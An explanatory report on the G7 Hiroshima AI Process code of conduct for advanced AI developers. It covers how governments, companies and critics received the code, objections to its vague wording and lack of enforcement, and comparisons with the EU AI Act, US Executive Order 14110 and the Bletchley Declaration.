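# Reception and critique of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process framework and its voluntary approach

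## What did the G7 agree in 2023, and who welcomed it?

The Hiroshima AI Process is the Group of Seven's (G7's) work on common rules for advanced artificial intelligence. The G7 is a forum of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty and cannot make law. The chair rotates yearly, and Japan held it in 2023. The leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit that May, and by December they had endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework ("the framework"). Its best-known part is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

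The G7 relied heavily on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body in which 38 mostly rich countries compare policies and agree on standards. The G7 texts build on the AI principles the OECD issued in 2019.

All of this is soft law, meaning rules or guidance that states agree on but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. A company that ignores the code isn't fined. Soft law can still have effects, because legislators may copy it into statutes, customers may ask for it in contracts, and a company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation.

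### From the summit to the framework

The May summit came half a year after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards*, the leaders agreed on a ministerial forum to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and spoke of "gaps and fragmentation in global technology governance". On 31 May the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it would work on a code of conduct. In September the G7 digital ministers agreed on the outline of the package. According to their statement, it would consist of an OECD report, guiding principles, a code of conduct and joint projects.

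In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code, which came out first. They called on developers to commit to the code and told their ministers to finish the rest of the framework by the end of the year. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, and the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. The digital ministers endorsed the complete framework online on 1 December, and the leaders did so on 6 December.

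### What the framework contains

The G7 digital ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 sets out the framework's four parts. The OECD's report surveys the risks and opportunities of generative AI that G7 members thought most pressing. The Guiding Principles began in October as 11 principles for developers. In December the ministers extended them to "all AI actors", including users, "when and as relevant and appropriate". They also added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The joint projects, with partners such as UNESCO, deal mainly with disinformation and trust in AI-generated content.

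The code takes the 11 principles for developers and adds practical detail under each. In shortened form, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on organisations to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent external testing;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
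3. publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academia;
5. write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, where technically feasible;
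8. give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of their data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The actions vary in detail. Under the first, the G7 lists dangers for testers to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Other actions are close to statements of good intentions.

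Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse the code. The G7 offers it as "voluntary guidance" for use while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. In December the ministers promised a public list of the organisations that commit to the code, and proposals for monitoring tools. The promise of monitoring tools led to the OECD questionnaire that companies have been able to answer since 2025.

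### How governments presented it

The G7 ministers, meeting under a Japanese chair, called the Hiroshima framework "the first successful international framework" to combine guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. The Government of Japan (2024) later shortened this to "the world's first international framework". The ministers' wording is safer, because the OECD's international AI principles were already four years old. The G7 added a set of actions addressed directly to the developers of the most capable systems.

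Japanese officials were also proud of how quickly the framework was finished. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs Japan's AI Strategy Council, stressed that it was ready seven months after the process launched, which he said mattered because the technology was moving quickly. According to the same government article, the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could all accept it, but Matsuo thought it a great achievement that the code was as specific as it was.

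The European Commission had to reconcile the voluntary code with the EU AI Act, a binding law it was negotiating at the same time. According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the code would "complement, at international level, the legally binding rules" of the Act. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called on AI developers to sign and implement the code "as soon as possible". The Commission expected to announce the first signatories soon, though Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted on publication day that no list was out yet.

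Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, had given the fullest justification a few weeks earlier, at a United Nations forum on internet governance in Kyoto. Foo (2023) reported for Reuters that Jourová called a code of conduct a strong basis for safety and said it would act as a bridge until regulation is in place. The Commission was already promoting a voluntary code in the spring to fill the gap left by slow legislation, according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023). Companies can adopt a code at once, whereas a law takes years to negotiate and more time to come into force, and new AI models arrive every few months.

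That is a good argument for the EU, where the law was nearly finished, but a weaker one elsewhere. Foo pointed out that Japan, the United States and countries in Southeast Asia had taken a more hands-off approach than the EU, and the G7 code lets each jurisdiction take its own approach. In a country that plans no AI law, no law is due to replace the interim code, so it becomes permanent by default.

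### What companies said

The first corporate reactions were warm. On the day the code appeared, Inflection AI, a chatbot developer then led by Mustafa Suleyman, published *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. The company listed all 11 actions, added "we support them all", and said that "a group of leading AI companies" did the same.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on 5 November with *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), in which it supported the code and said that the code would inform its practices. It also described the code as a possible baseline for "international best practice and domestic regulations", provided that enough governments and companies endorsed it, a position close to Jourová's view of the code as a step towards law. The company added that its internal safety policy could be a prototype for regulation but not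 an alternative to it.

Supporting the code probably required little new from the companies. Both firms pointed out that it builds on the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies earlier in 2023. Inflection had signed those in July, so much of the G7 text repeated promises it had already made. Inflection saw the benefit as extending the same commitments beyond the United States.

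Industry associations were also supportive but wanted changes. In October, SIIA (2023), which represents software and information companies, commented on the draft principles and asked the G7 to clarify the word "organizations", because some duties suit a system's developer and others suit its deployer, the business that puts it to use. It also recommended using definitions that the EU and the United States had already agreed, so that companies would face fewer conflicting rules. *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), published by BSA, another software association, and dated 9 November, praised the G7's leadership and recommended improvements to the principles. In December, the ministers partly addressed SIIA's point by recognising that different actors have "different responsibilities", but they did not divide the duties between developers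 and deployers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced support for the process in May 2024. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), he joined an event in Paris online, emphasised the important role of the principles and the code, and hoped that countries of the Global South would take part. Google and Microsoft contributed short entries to an action plan that supporters of the process issued in March 2026. In these entries, Google describes its model cards (standard documents about what a model does and how it performs) as in line with the process, and Microsoft offers to share information about its governance practices. Both companies present the work they describe as existing practice. The entries are evidence of goodwill, but they give little indication of whether the code changed anything inside either company.

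### Support beyond the G7

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group launched in Paris on 2 May 2024, during the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, with 49 countries and regions. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, the Japanese prime minister argued that because AI affects humanity at large, many countries should share a common understanding of its use and development.

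The group was less broad than its 49 members might suggest. The foreign ministry's list includes the G7 countries, the EU as a separate member, and all 27 EU member states. Only seven of the 49 belonged to neither the EU nor the OECD: Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. China and all African countries were absent.

Later members have changed the makeup of the Friends Group somewhat. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) listed 57 countries and one region in October 2025, after Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt had joined. By March 2026 the total was 66, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Thirty-four of the 66 members took part in the Tokyo meeting. Cambodia and Peru sent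 ministers, and Brazil attended as an observer.

Joining the group commits a country to very little. The foreign ministry defines it as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". When Australia joined, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) also described the framework as a voluntary set of principles, and hoped that membership would bring more Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion.

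The plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted in Tokyo consists of workshops, seminars, training courses and shared web pages, each led by governments or organisations that volunteered. Singapore and Japan are comparing the code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Thailand is hosting a workshop on an OECD policy toolkit, and the World Bank and Japan are running courses on AI skills and infrastructure. Some of this may well be useful to a government with few AI specialists. But the plan does not require members to pass laws, apply the code to domestic companies or report on progress, so growing membership indicates diplomatic sympathy rather than adoption of the code.

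### The countries left out

Critics of such arrangements object that a small group of rich democracies wrote the rules for a technology used worldwide. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. It counted which countries were party to each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system, including the G7 ministers' statement of 2023. The seven G7 countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries were party to none. The 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia and Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none from the group of Western countries.

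The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample includes a G7 statement and so no country outside the G7 could have scored seven out of seven. The figure of 118 is much more reliable, since it would be the same without the G7 statement. However, the sample leaves out the Friends Group and UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

The Advisory Body gave two reasons why the gap matters. One is fairness: people whom a technology affects should have a say in its rules. The other is practical. If the rules cover only part of the world, governments elsewhere can compete by lowering their standards, and nobody has a reliable way to handle an incident that crosses borders. Agustina Callegari and Khalid Alaamer of the World Economic Forum share part of this worry. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, warn that many developing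 countries "risk being shaped by external standards rather than defining their own". Yet they regard the Hiroshima process as part of the remedy, because a country without AI institutions can align itself with shared principles before it writes formal rules. (The Forum is itself a partner of the process.)

The G7 attributes the agreement to shared values. The ministers wrote in December 2023 that the framework "shows that democracies can act quickly", and the leaders, in their statement of 6 December, tied the goal of trustworthy AI to "our shared democratic values". This explanation has some merit. Seven governments and the EU agreed on a text in months despite quite different views on regulation, and talks that included China would almost certainly have taken longer or produced something vaguer.

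But the answer explains only the speed of the agreement and does not address the question of fairness. The Friends Group also weakens that answer, because its founding members included Laos, a one-party state, and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. If such governments can support the principles, democratic values were hardly a condition for accepting them. The G7 wrote the text without the newcomers. Its leaders did order consultation with developing and emerging economies, but in the same 30 October statement that announced the finished code.

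Wider forums have since opened. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). That year, 29 countries also agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists among the signatories Serbia, a founding member of the Friends Group, and Brazil, which had sent observers to the Tokyo meeting in March.

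## What are the objections to the code's wording and lack of legal force?

Critics' two main complaints are that the code's wording is so loose that companies with very different practices can all claim to follow it, and that no authority can act against a company that ignores it. The complaints are connected, because a court or regulator can only enforce a rule if it is clear what would break it.

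### How much does action 1 require?

Action 1, on identifying and reducing risks, is a fair test of the complaint about wording because it is the longest of the 11 actions and among the most detailed. The G7 asks developers to take "appropriate measures" and to apply "appropriate mitigation". Their tests should "seek to ensure" that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks". They should pay attention to seven areas of risk "as appropriate", and above the list of actions the G7 adds that they should act in a manner "commensurate to the risks". The G7 never explains who decides what is appropriate or how much risk is unreasonable, so in practice the developer decides.

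Two developers releasing similar models could both truthfully claim to follow action 1, even if one tested its model far less thoroughly. The first might give three outside laboratories two months with its model, ask them to test whether it helps with biological weapons and hacking, and postpone the release until it has fixed what they find. The second might have its own staff test the model for a few days at three points in development, then pay a consultant to spend an afternoon trying to provoke offensive answers. Its managers might decide that biological weapons aren't a relevant risk for an office assistant and note this in an internal file. Both could make the claim because they combined internal with external testing, tested at several stages before release, considered the risks they thought appropriate and kept records.

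The wording does rule out some conduct, such as using no outside testers or testing only after release. Some other actions are firmer. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Action 6 includes a programme for detecting insider threats.

Specialists, including some who want the code to succeed, have mostly agreed with critics of its wording. In *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a March 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson judged the 11 principles "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without further specification. They wanted the G7 to turn the principles into tasks that someone could monitor and enforce, with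 advice from companies on what is technically feasible. CSIS disclosed that the report was funded by the Japanese government, which launched the Hiroshima process. That is a reason to discount the report's praise for the process, but hardly its criticism.

Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, who work at Japanese law schools, reached much the same conclusion in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* later in 2024, writing that the code "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance". In a journal version of the report, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), they wrote more mildly that the lack of specificity "currently limits its practical utility".

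They also compared the code with policies across the G7 and found substantial overlap, which they took as a sign that the code could help connect different national rules. Loose wording probably accounts for part of that overlap, because almost any policy on AI risk is compatible with a request for appropriate measures. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells ran into this problem in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, written just before the Bletchley summit, when he compared the G7 principles with the British government's five principles for AI. He found that the G7 aimed higher on sharing information about incidents and on watermarking, but that on everything else it was "close to impossible" to establish which set was more demanding.

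There are decent arguments for the code's loose wording. The drafters were writing for universities and public bodies as well as large companies, and a testing schedule that suits one may be useless to another. Loose wording also stays useful for longer. In October 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, the G7 asked testers to consider "the effects of system interaction and tool use", and that phrase still covers much of what worries people about agents. A list of approved tests from the same month would be badly out of date.

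Detail can also come from other documents, such as technical standards. Gerundino, Hearn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a policy brief for the G7's network of think tanks, used action 1 as their example. A standard for it, they wrote, could describe:

- the types of risk and the criteria for assessing them
- the methods of testing, inspection or certification
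- the documents a developer must keep
- the way to evaluate the results
- the scheme for checking that a developer conforms

This is a practical proposal, but the long list also shows how much the G7 left open. Sanchez-Graells was wary of the whole approach. Industry has a large role in writing technical standards, so if governments stop at general principles, companies may end up writing the rules that matter.

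### What is missing from the code?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa also listed subjects that a revised code should cover, including the meaning of "advanced AI systems". The G7 refers to "the most advanced" foundation models and generative systems without giving a criterion, such as the computing power used in training, the size of the dataset or the kinds of input a model accepts. A firm that adapts a medium-sized model for hospitals can't tell whether the G7 meant to include it. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noticed the same gap within two days of the code's publication. In *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), the firm added that it was unclear how companies should comply in practice with the action on data and privacy.

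The missing definition does little harm while the code is voluntary, because any organisation may follow it and none will be penalised for misjudging its scope. Habuka and Socol de la Osa themselves thought the G7 probably wanted room to adapt as the technology changed. The missing definition would matter much more if a legislator or a court relied on the text.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa also asked for a comprehensive list of typical risks, a criticism that is only partly justified. Action 1 already names seven areas, from weapons and hacking to bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Copyright and environmental damage come up under other actions. Of their examples, only the effect of automation on jobs and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are missing. Their related request for a way to sort systems by potential harm is stronger.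 The G7 tells developers to take a "risk-based approach", but as Sanchez-Graells pointed out, it provides no method for assessing risks or dividing them into tiers. Two companies could therefore give the same model opposite risk ratings.

The code has no system of audits or certification. Action 1 includes external testing of models, but an auditor would check whether a company's account of its own practices is true. Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed regular audits throughout a system's life, as well as certification and registration for high-risk advanced systems.

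The code also contains nothing about how someone who loses a job or a court case because of a faulty AI system can complain or obtain compensation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested that developers could offer ways to settle disputes, and that G7 members could discuss shifting the burden of proof so that victims would no longer have to prove how a system caused the harm. The first idea would fit into a voluntary code, but the second needs legislation, so it's a little unfair to fault a code of conduct for omitting it.

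The last of the main gaps that Habuka and Socol de la Osa identify concerns governments. The G7 reminds states of their duties under human rights law, but it gives no specific guidance for police forces or welfare offices that use AI to make decisions about people. They wanted rules on the legal basis for such uses, their aims, oversight and redress. At the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), held in Cernobbio in October, ministers later welcomed a separate toolkit for AI in the public sector, which the OECD and UNESCO had helped to prepare. Like the code, the toolkit is guidance, and the code still has no section on government use.

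The code also omits gender, according to Jelena Cupać, a political scientist in Berlin who searched the main international AI documents for references to it. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) reports that the Guiding Principles do not mention gender either, and that the code does not call for diversity in the teams that build AI. The OECD's AI principles mention gender once, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has a whole policy area on it. The omission is particularly odd for the G7, whose leaders made 24 commitments on AI at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted eight that promoted gender equality.

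Cupać accepts that the code covers gender implicitly, through its references to fairness, non-discrimination and harmful bias. Whether that is enough depends on how developers apply those terms. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after it turned out to mark down applications that mentioned women's organisations. A developer that takes "harmful bias" seriously would test for this, but the G7 leaves each developer to choose which biases to look for. Cupać studied texts rather than company behaviour, so her paper cannot show whether an explicit mention of gender would lead to more testing.

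### No signature, no verifier, no penalty

The code has no means of enforcement. The G7 invites organisations to endorse it, but the text sets out no signing procedure and does not explain what an endorsement commits them to. No verifier has the power to inspect a company and decide whether it has kept its word, and there is no penalty for breaking it, not even removal from a list. After the G7 ministers met in December 2023, Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* concluded that each G7 country would have to impose its own rules.

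Sanchez-Graells objected that the G7 presents some existing legal duties as good practice. Action 11 encourages companies to protect personal data and respect copyright, and its final line adds that they "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks". He thought that legal compliance should have been the starting point, along with a renewed promise from G7 governments to enforce those laws. A voluntary code can't weaken a data protection statute, but the order of the text could give a hurried reader the impression that legal duties are optional.

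The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organisation, has asked the G7 directly for binding rules. As CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records, its president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, addressed a statement to the G7 leaders on 2 June 2025. They welcomed the process as "critical progress" and called the first company reports a meaningful step. Yet they warned that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable policies. They asked G7 members to:

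- ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- prohibit AI technologies that violate human rights
- require the termination of any AI system that escapes human control
- guarantee transparency, human oversight and a way to contest decisions wherever AI affects people's rights

CAIDP belongs to the process's Partners' Community, which consists of companies, international bodies and civil society groups attached to the Friends Group. Its criticism therefore comes from a participant that considers the voluntary work useful but insufficient. Membership gives such groups access but little power. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states consult widely on AI but keep control of the agenda, negotiations and implementation. He cites the Hiroshima process as an example because the G7 lets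 each jurisdiction apply the code in its own way.

Other critics have proposed something between a voluntary code and a full AI law. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, suggested that governments could require domestic AI organisations to report on how they manage risks, either through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding. The second method needs no new AI statute and would give companies a financial reason to report, but it would only reach those that want government business. Y7, the G7's official youth group, also urged leaders in its *Call to action on G7 Leaders to fight the polycrisis* (2026) to develop an international framework for civil and military AI with "mechanisms ensuring effective and cooperative implementation".

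### How could a voluntary code have legal effects?

Defenders of the code reply that binding rules were not an option in 2023, when the EU was finishing a detailed AI law and Britain had decided against one. Sanchez-Graells found it striking that both could support the same text, and took this as a sign that it left them a great deal of leeway. A more sympathetic reader could argue that this leeway made agreement possible within months. Cleary Gottlieb mentioned that, besides speed, people value voluntary codes because lawmakers can learn from companies' experience with them. This goes beyond Jourová's argument about a bridge to regulation, because the interim period would also serve as a trial.

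Habuka and Socol de la Osa give the fullest account of the ways a code without legal force could still change what companies do.

A company's board adopts the code as policy because it thinks this is good management or expects similar rules to become law. Managers then write procedures and train staff, and employees can cite the policy when the company considers skipping a test to meet a deadline.

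A bank that buys an AI system can require the supplier by contract to follow the code. The voluntary code then becomes binding between the two companies, and the bank can sue for breach if the supplier doesn't follow it.

When someone sues a developer for negligence, a court may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. It can look at recognised codes for evidence of what a careful developer does.

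Lawmakers can copy the code into a statute or refer to it in one, and existing regulators can also use it. Cleary Gottlieb thought that Britain's competition, financial and data protection authorities might draw on the G7 texts when they apply current rules to AI.

These effects are plausible, and lawyers know similar ones from other fields. But Habuka and Socol de la Osa base the argument on general scholarship about soft law, not on a contract or judgment that relied on the G7 code. The vague wording also weakens most of the channels. The bank's lawyers would struggle to prove that a supplier had failed to take "appropriate measures". In a negligence case, the second developer in the example above could defend itself by pointing out that it had done everything on the code's list. More precise wording would expose careless companies and help both careful companies and injured people.

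### Did the code reach national rules?

Japan is the best example of how the G7's principles enter national policy. In April 2024 its ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, a risk management tool for companies. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, the guidelines directly incorporate the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI. Japanese companies are much more likely to read a document from their own government than a summit text.

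The example only partly supports the theory. The guidelines are voluntary, like the code, and added no verification or penalties to the principles. Japan also chaired the G7 during the drafting, so its adoption of principles it helped write is weak evidence of the code's influence on more reluctant governments.

In their 2024 report for CSIS, Habuka and Socol de la Osa named Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as a way to turn the code's principles into enforceable regulation. The act, part of Bill C-27, would have imposed requirements on "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The journal version of their article, published the following month, still called the act an "upcoming law". Da Mota and colleagues reported that in June, Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would not pursue comprehensive AI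 regulation alone.

The bill failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the G7 text, but its failure shows how much the legislative route depends on events the G7 can't control, such as a change of government or a crowded parliamentary calendar. Solomon's remark also suggests that if each country waits for the others to legislate first, an international code that leaves regulation to each country will not break the deadlock. The most ambitious proposal of this kind, to give the code a formal role under the EU AI Act, depended on the G7 first making the text more precise.

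### Has the G7 revised the text?

In October 2023 the G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to review and update it "as necessary". Later versions could answer many of the objections to its wording by filling the gaps. Allen and Adamson hoped the G7 would expand and finalise the language during Italy's 2024 presidency.

The code's 11 actions have apparently not been revised since the G7 leaders published them in October 2023. At Cernobbio in October 2024, the ministers discussed the trial of a reporting questionnaire and a brand for companies that take part, but their statement mentions no change to the code. CAIDP's list of the process's documents, which runs to the spring of 2026, contains no revised version.

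Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, observed that G7 leaders meeting in Canada in June 2025 mostly set aside governance of the most capable models and concentrated on economic growth and AI adoption. In December, G7 ministers (2025) did build on the Hiroshima process, with a toolkit for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. The toolkit may well help a small firm choose a suitable chatbot, but the developers to whom the G7 addressed the code are still working from the 2023 text. The OECD, by contrast, began testing a second version of the questionnaire about the code in March 2026.

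## How does the framework compare with the EU AI Act, the US executive order and the Bletchley Declaration?

The G7 code, the US executive order and the Bletchley Declaration date from the same week, and the EU AI Act followed in 2024 after three years of negotiation. The thresholds in the table are expressed as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which regulators use as a rough proxy for its capability.

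| | G7 code | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 30 October 2023 | In force since 1 August 2024 | 30 October 2023 | 1–2 November 2023 |
| **Legal form** | Voluntary guidance | Binding EU law | Presidential order with a reporting duty for companies | Political declaration |
| **Addressed to** | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Federal agencies and, through them, AI developers and owners of large computing clusters | The governments that agreed to it |
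| **Systems covered** | "The most advanced" systems, no threshold | AI systems by level of risk; strictest rules for models presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data | "Frontier" AI, no threshold |
| **Main duties** | 11 actions on testing, transparency, security and other subjects | For the most capable models: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Cooperate on research and risk-based policies |
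| **Enforcement** | None | European Commission for models, with fines; mostly national authorities for other systems | Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act | None |
| **Status in late 2026** | Available for use, 2023 text | Model rules enforceable since August 2026; high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | Stands as a political statement |

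### What happens when a test finds something dangerous?

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Before release, its testers find that the model gives a novice useful help with growing a dangerous virus.

Under action 1 of the G7 code, the company should have been looking for this danger, and should now reduce it by whatever measures it considers appropriate. The code is more ambitious about telling others. The G7 asks developers to publish a report under action 3, and under action 4 to share evaluation reports and information on "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" with governments, other companies and researchers, as appropriate. But the company could publish one sentence about "elevated biological risk" and a new filter, and nobody could demand more. It would also have good reason to keep the details out of a public report, because they might help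 someone grow the virus.

Under the EU AI Act, the company reports confidentially to a regulator with legal powers. Because its model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial tests and reduce the risks. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025.

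The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that rulebook breaks the duty into steps. The company defines tiers of risk in advance, based on measurable capabilities. If its tests show that the virus problem makes the risk unacceptable, it can't release the model until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. By the release date it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed. The report explains how each evaluation worked and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant one, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluators took part, the company must also justify their absence.

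The company still sets its own tiers and makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. Unlike under the G7 code, officials can compare this judgement with the raw test material. But the public may learn less, because the chapter requires companies to publish only summaries of their reports, and only "as necessary". On paper, the G7 code requires more public disclosure.

The European rules also set deadlines for reporting incidents after a model's release. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The G7 code encourages incident reporting but sets no deadline.

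In the United States, the same company would have had nothing to report under Executive Order 14110, because training its model took half the computation needed to reach the reporting threshold. If training had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the order would have required the company to tell the federal government about its training activities, its protection of the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and its red-teaming results (Federal Register, 2023). Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on testing, the company would have had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The reporting section did not itself require a company to run such tests, fix the problems they found or wait for permission to release the model.

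The Bletchley Declaration would have given the company very little to act on. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. It encourages them to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but does not specify any tests or reports.

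The example also shows a strength and a weakness of computing thresholds. A company can tell in advance whether training its model will take more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the model will count as one of the G7's "most advanced" systems. However, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to between five and fifteen providers. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

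### How did the code enter the EU negotiations?

When the G7 published the code, the EU's institutions were still arguing about whether the AI Act should regulate foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for them. France, Germany and Italy had endorsed the code as G7 members. On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks after it came out, the three countries circulated a joint paper against binding rules for these models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

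*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a paper by Italy, France and Germany, opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. These codes could follow the Hiroshima principles. The mandatory part was a model card for each model, with information such as its size, intended use, limitations, studies of bias and red-teaming for security. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report one another for breaking the code.

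No sanctions would apply at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment, but only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements. The Commission had welcomed the G7 code as a complement to binding law, but the three governments wanted its principles to replace part of that law.

They mainly argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications rather than in the technology. This is reasonable for uses such as recruitment software, where the harm depends on who uses a model and for what. It's much less convincing for a model that can explain how to grow a virus, because the danger is present in every application built on the model, and a small firm that licenses it may be unable to detect or remove that danger. The G7 code also undermines the argument, since it asks developers to check whether their models can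 copy themselves or lower the barriers to making weapons.

The three governments lost on the main point. The final Act imposes binding duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models of this kind, and extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The governments had explicitly opposed such a "two-tier approach".

They did get something close to two of their other ideas. Codes became a recognised way to show compliance, although with legal duties behind them. There was also a period without sanctions. The model rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only begin to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That date was fixed, regardless of how companies behaved in the meantime. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as adopted, the Commission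 can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Did the code earn a presumption of conformity?

Some members of the European Parliament involved in drafting the Act told CSIS, for its March 2024 report, that the code had directly inspired some sections. They thought it was the best available starting point for the EU's own codes of practice. They also wanted the G7 to develop it until companies that followed it would have a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators would treat them as compliant unless someone showed otherwise.

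(Readers who check the CSIS report against the Act may be confused. The report cites Article 52 of a draft and expands GPAI as "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence", an intergovernmental initiative. In the Act, the abbreviation stands for general-purpose AI. The duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55, and the rules on codes of practice are in Article 56.)

The Act's text supports the claim about inspiration, although CSIS did not name the politicians. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists systemic risks that "international approaches" have identified. Much of the list repeats action 1 of the G7 code almost word for word, including the chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". A phrase about unintended problems of control matches the Bletchley Declaration. The code's influence on the Act's binding duties is harder to establish, because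 Parliament voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023, four months before the code existed.

The G7 code of conduct never gained a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. CSIS had calculated that the G7 needed to make the code much more detailed by February 2025 to fit the EU's timetable, but the G7 did not change it.

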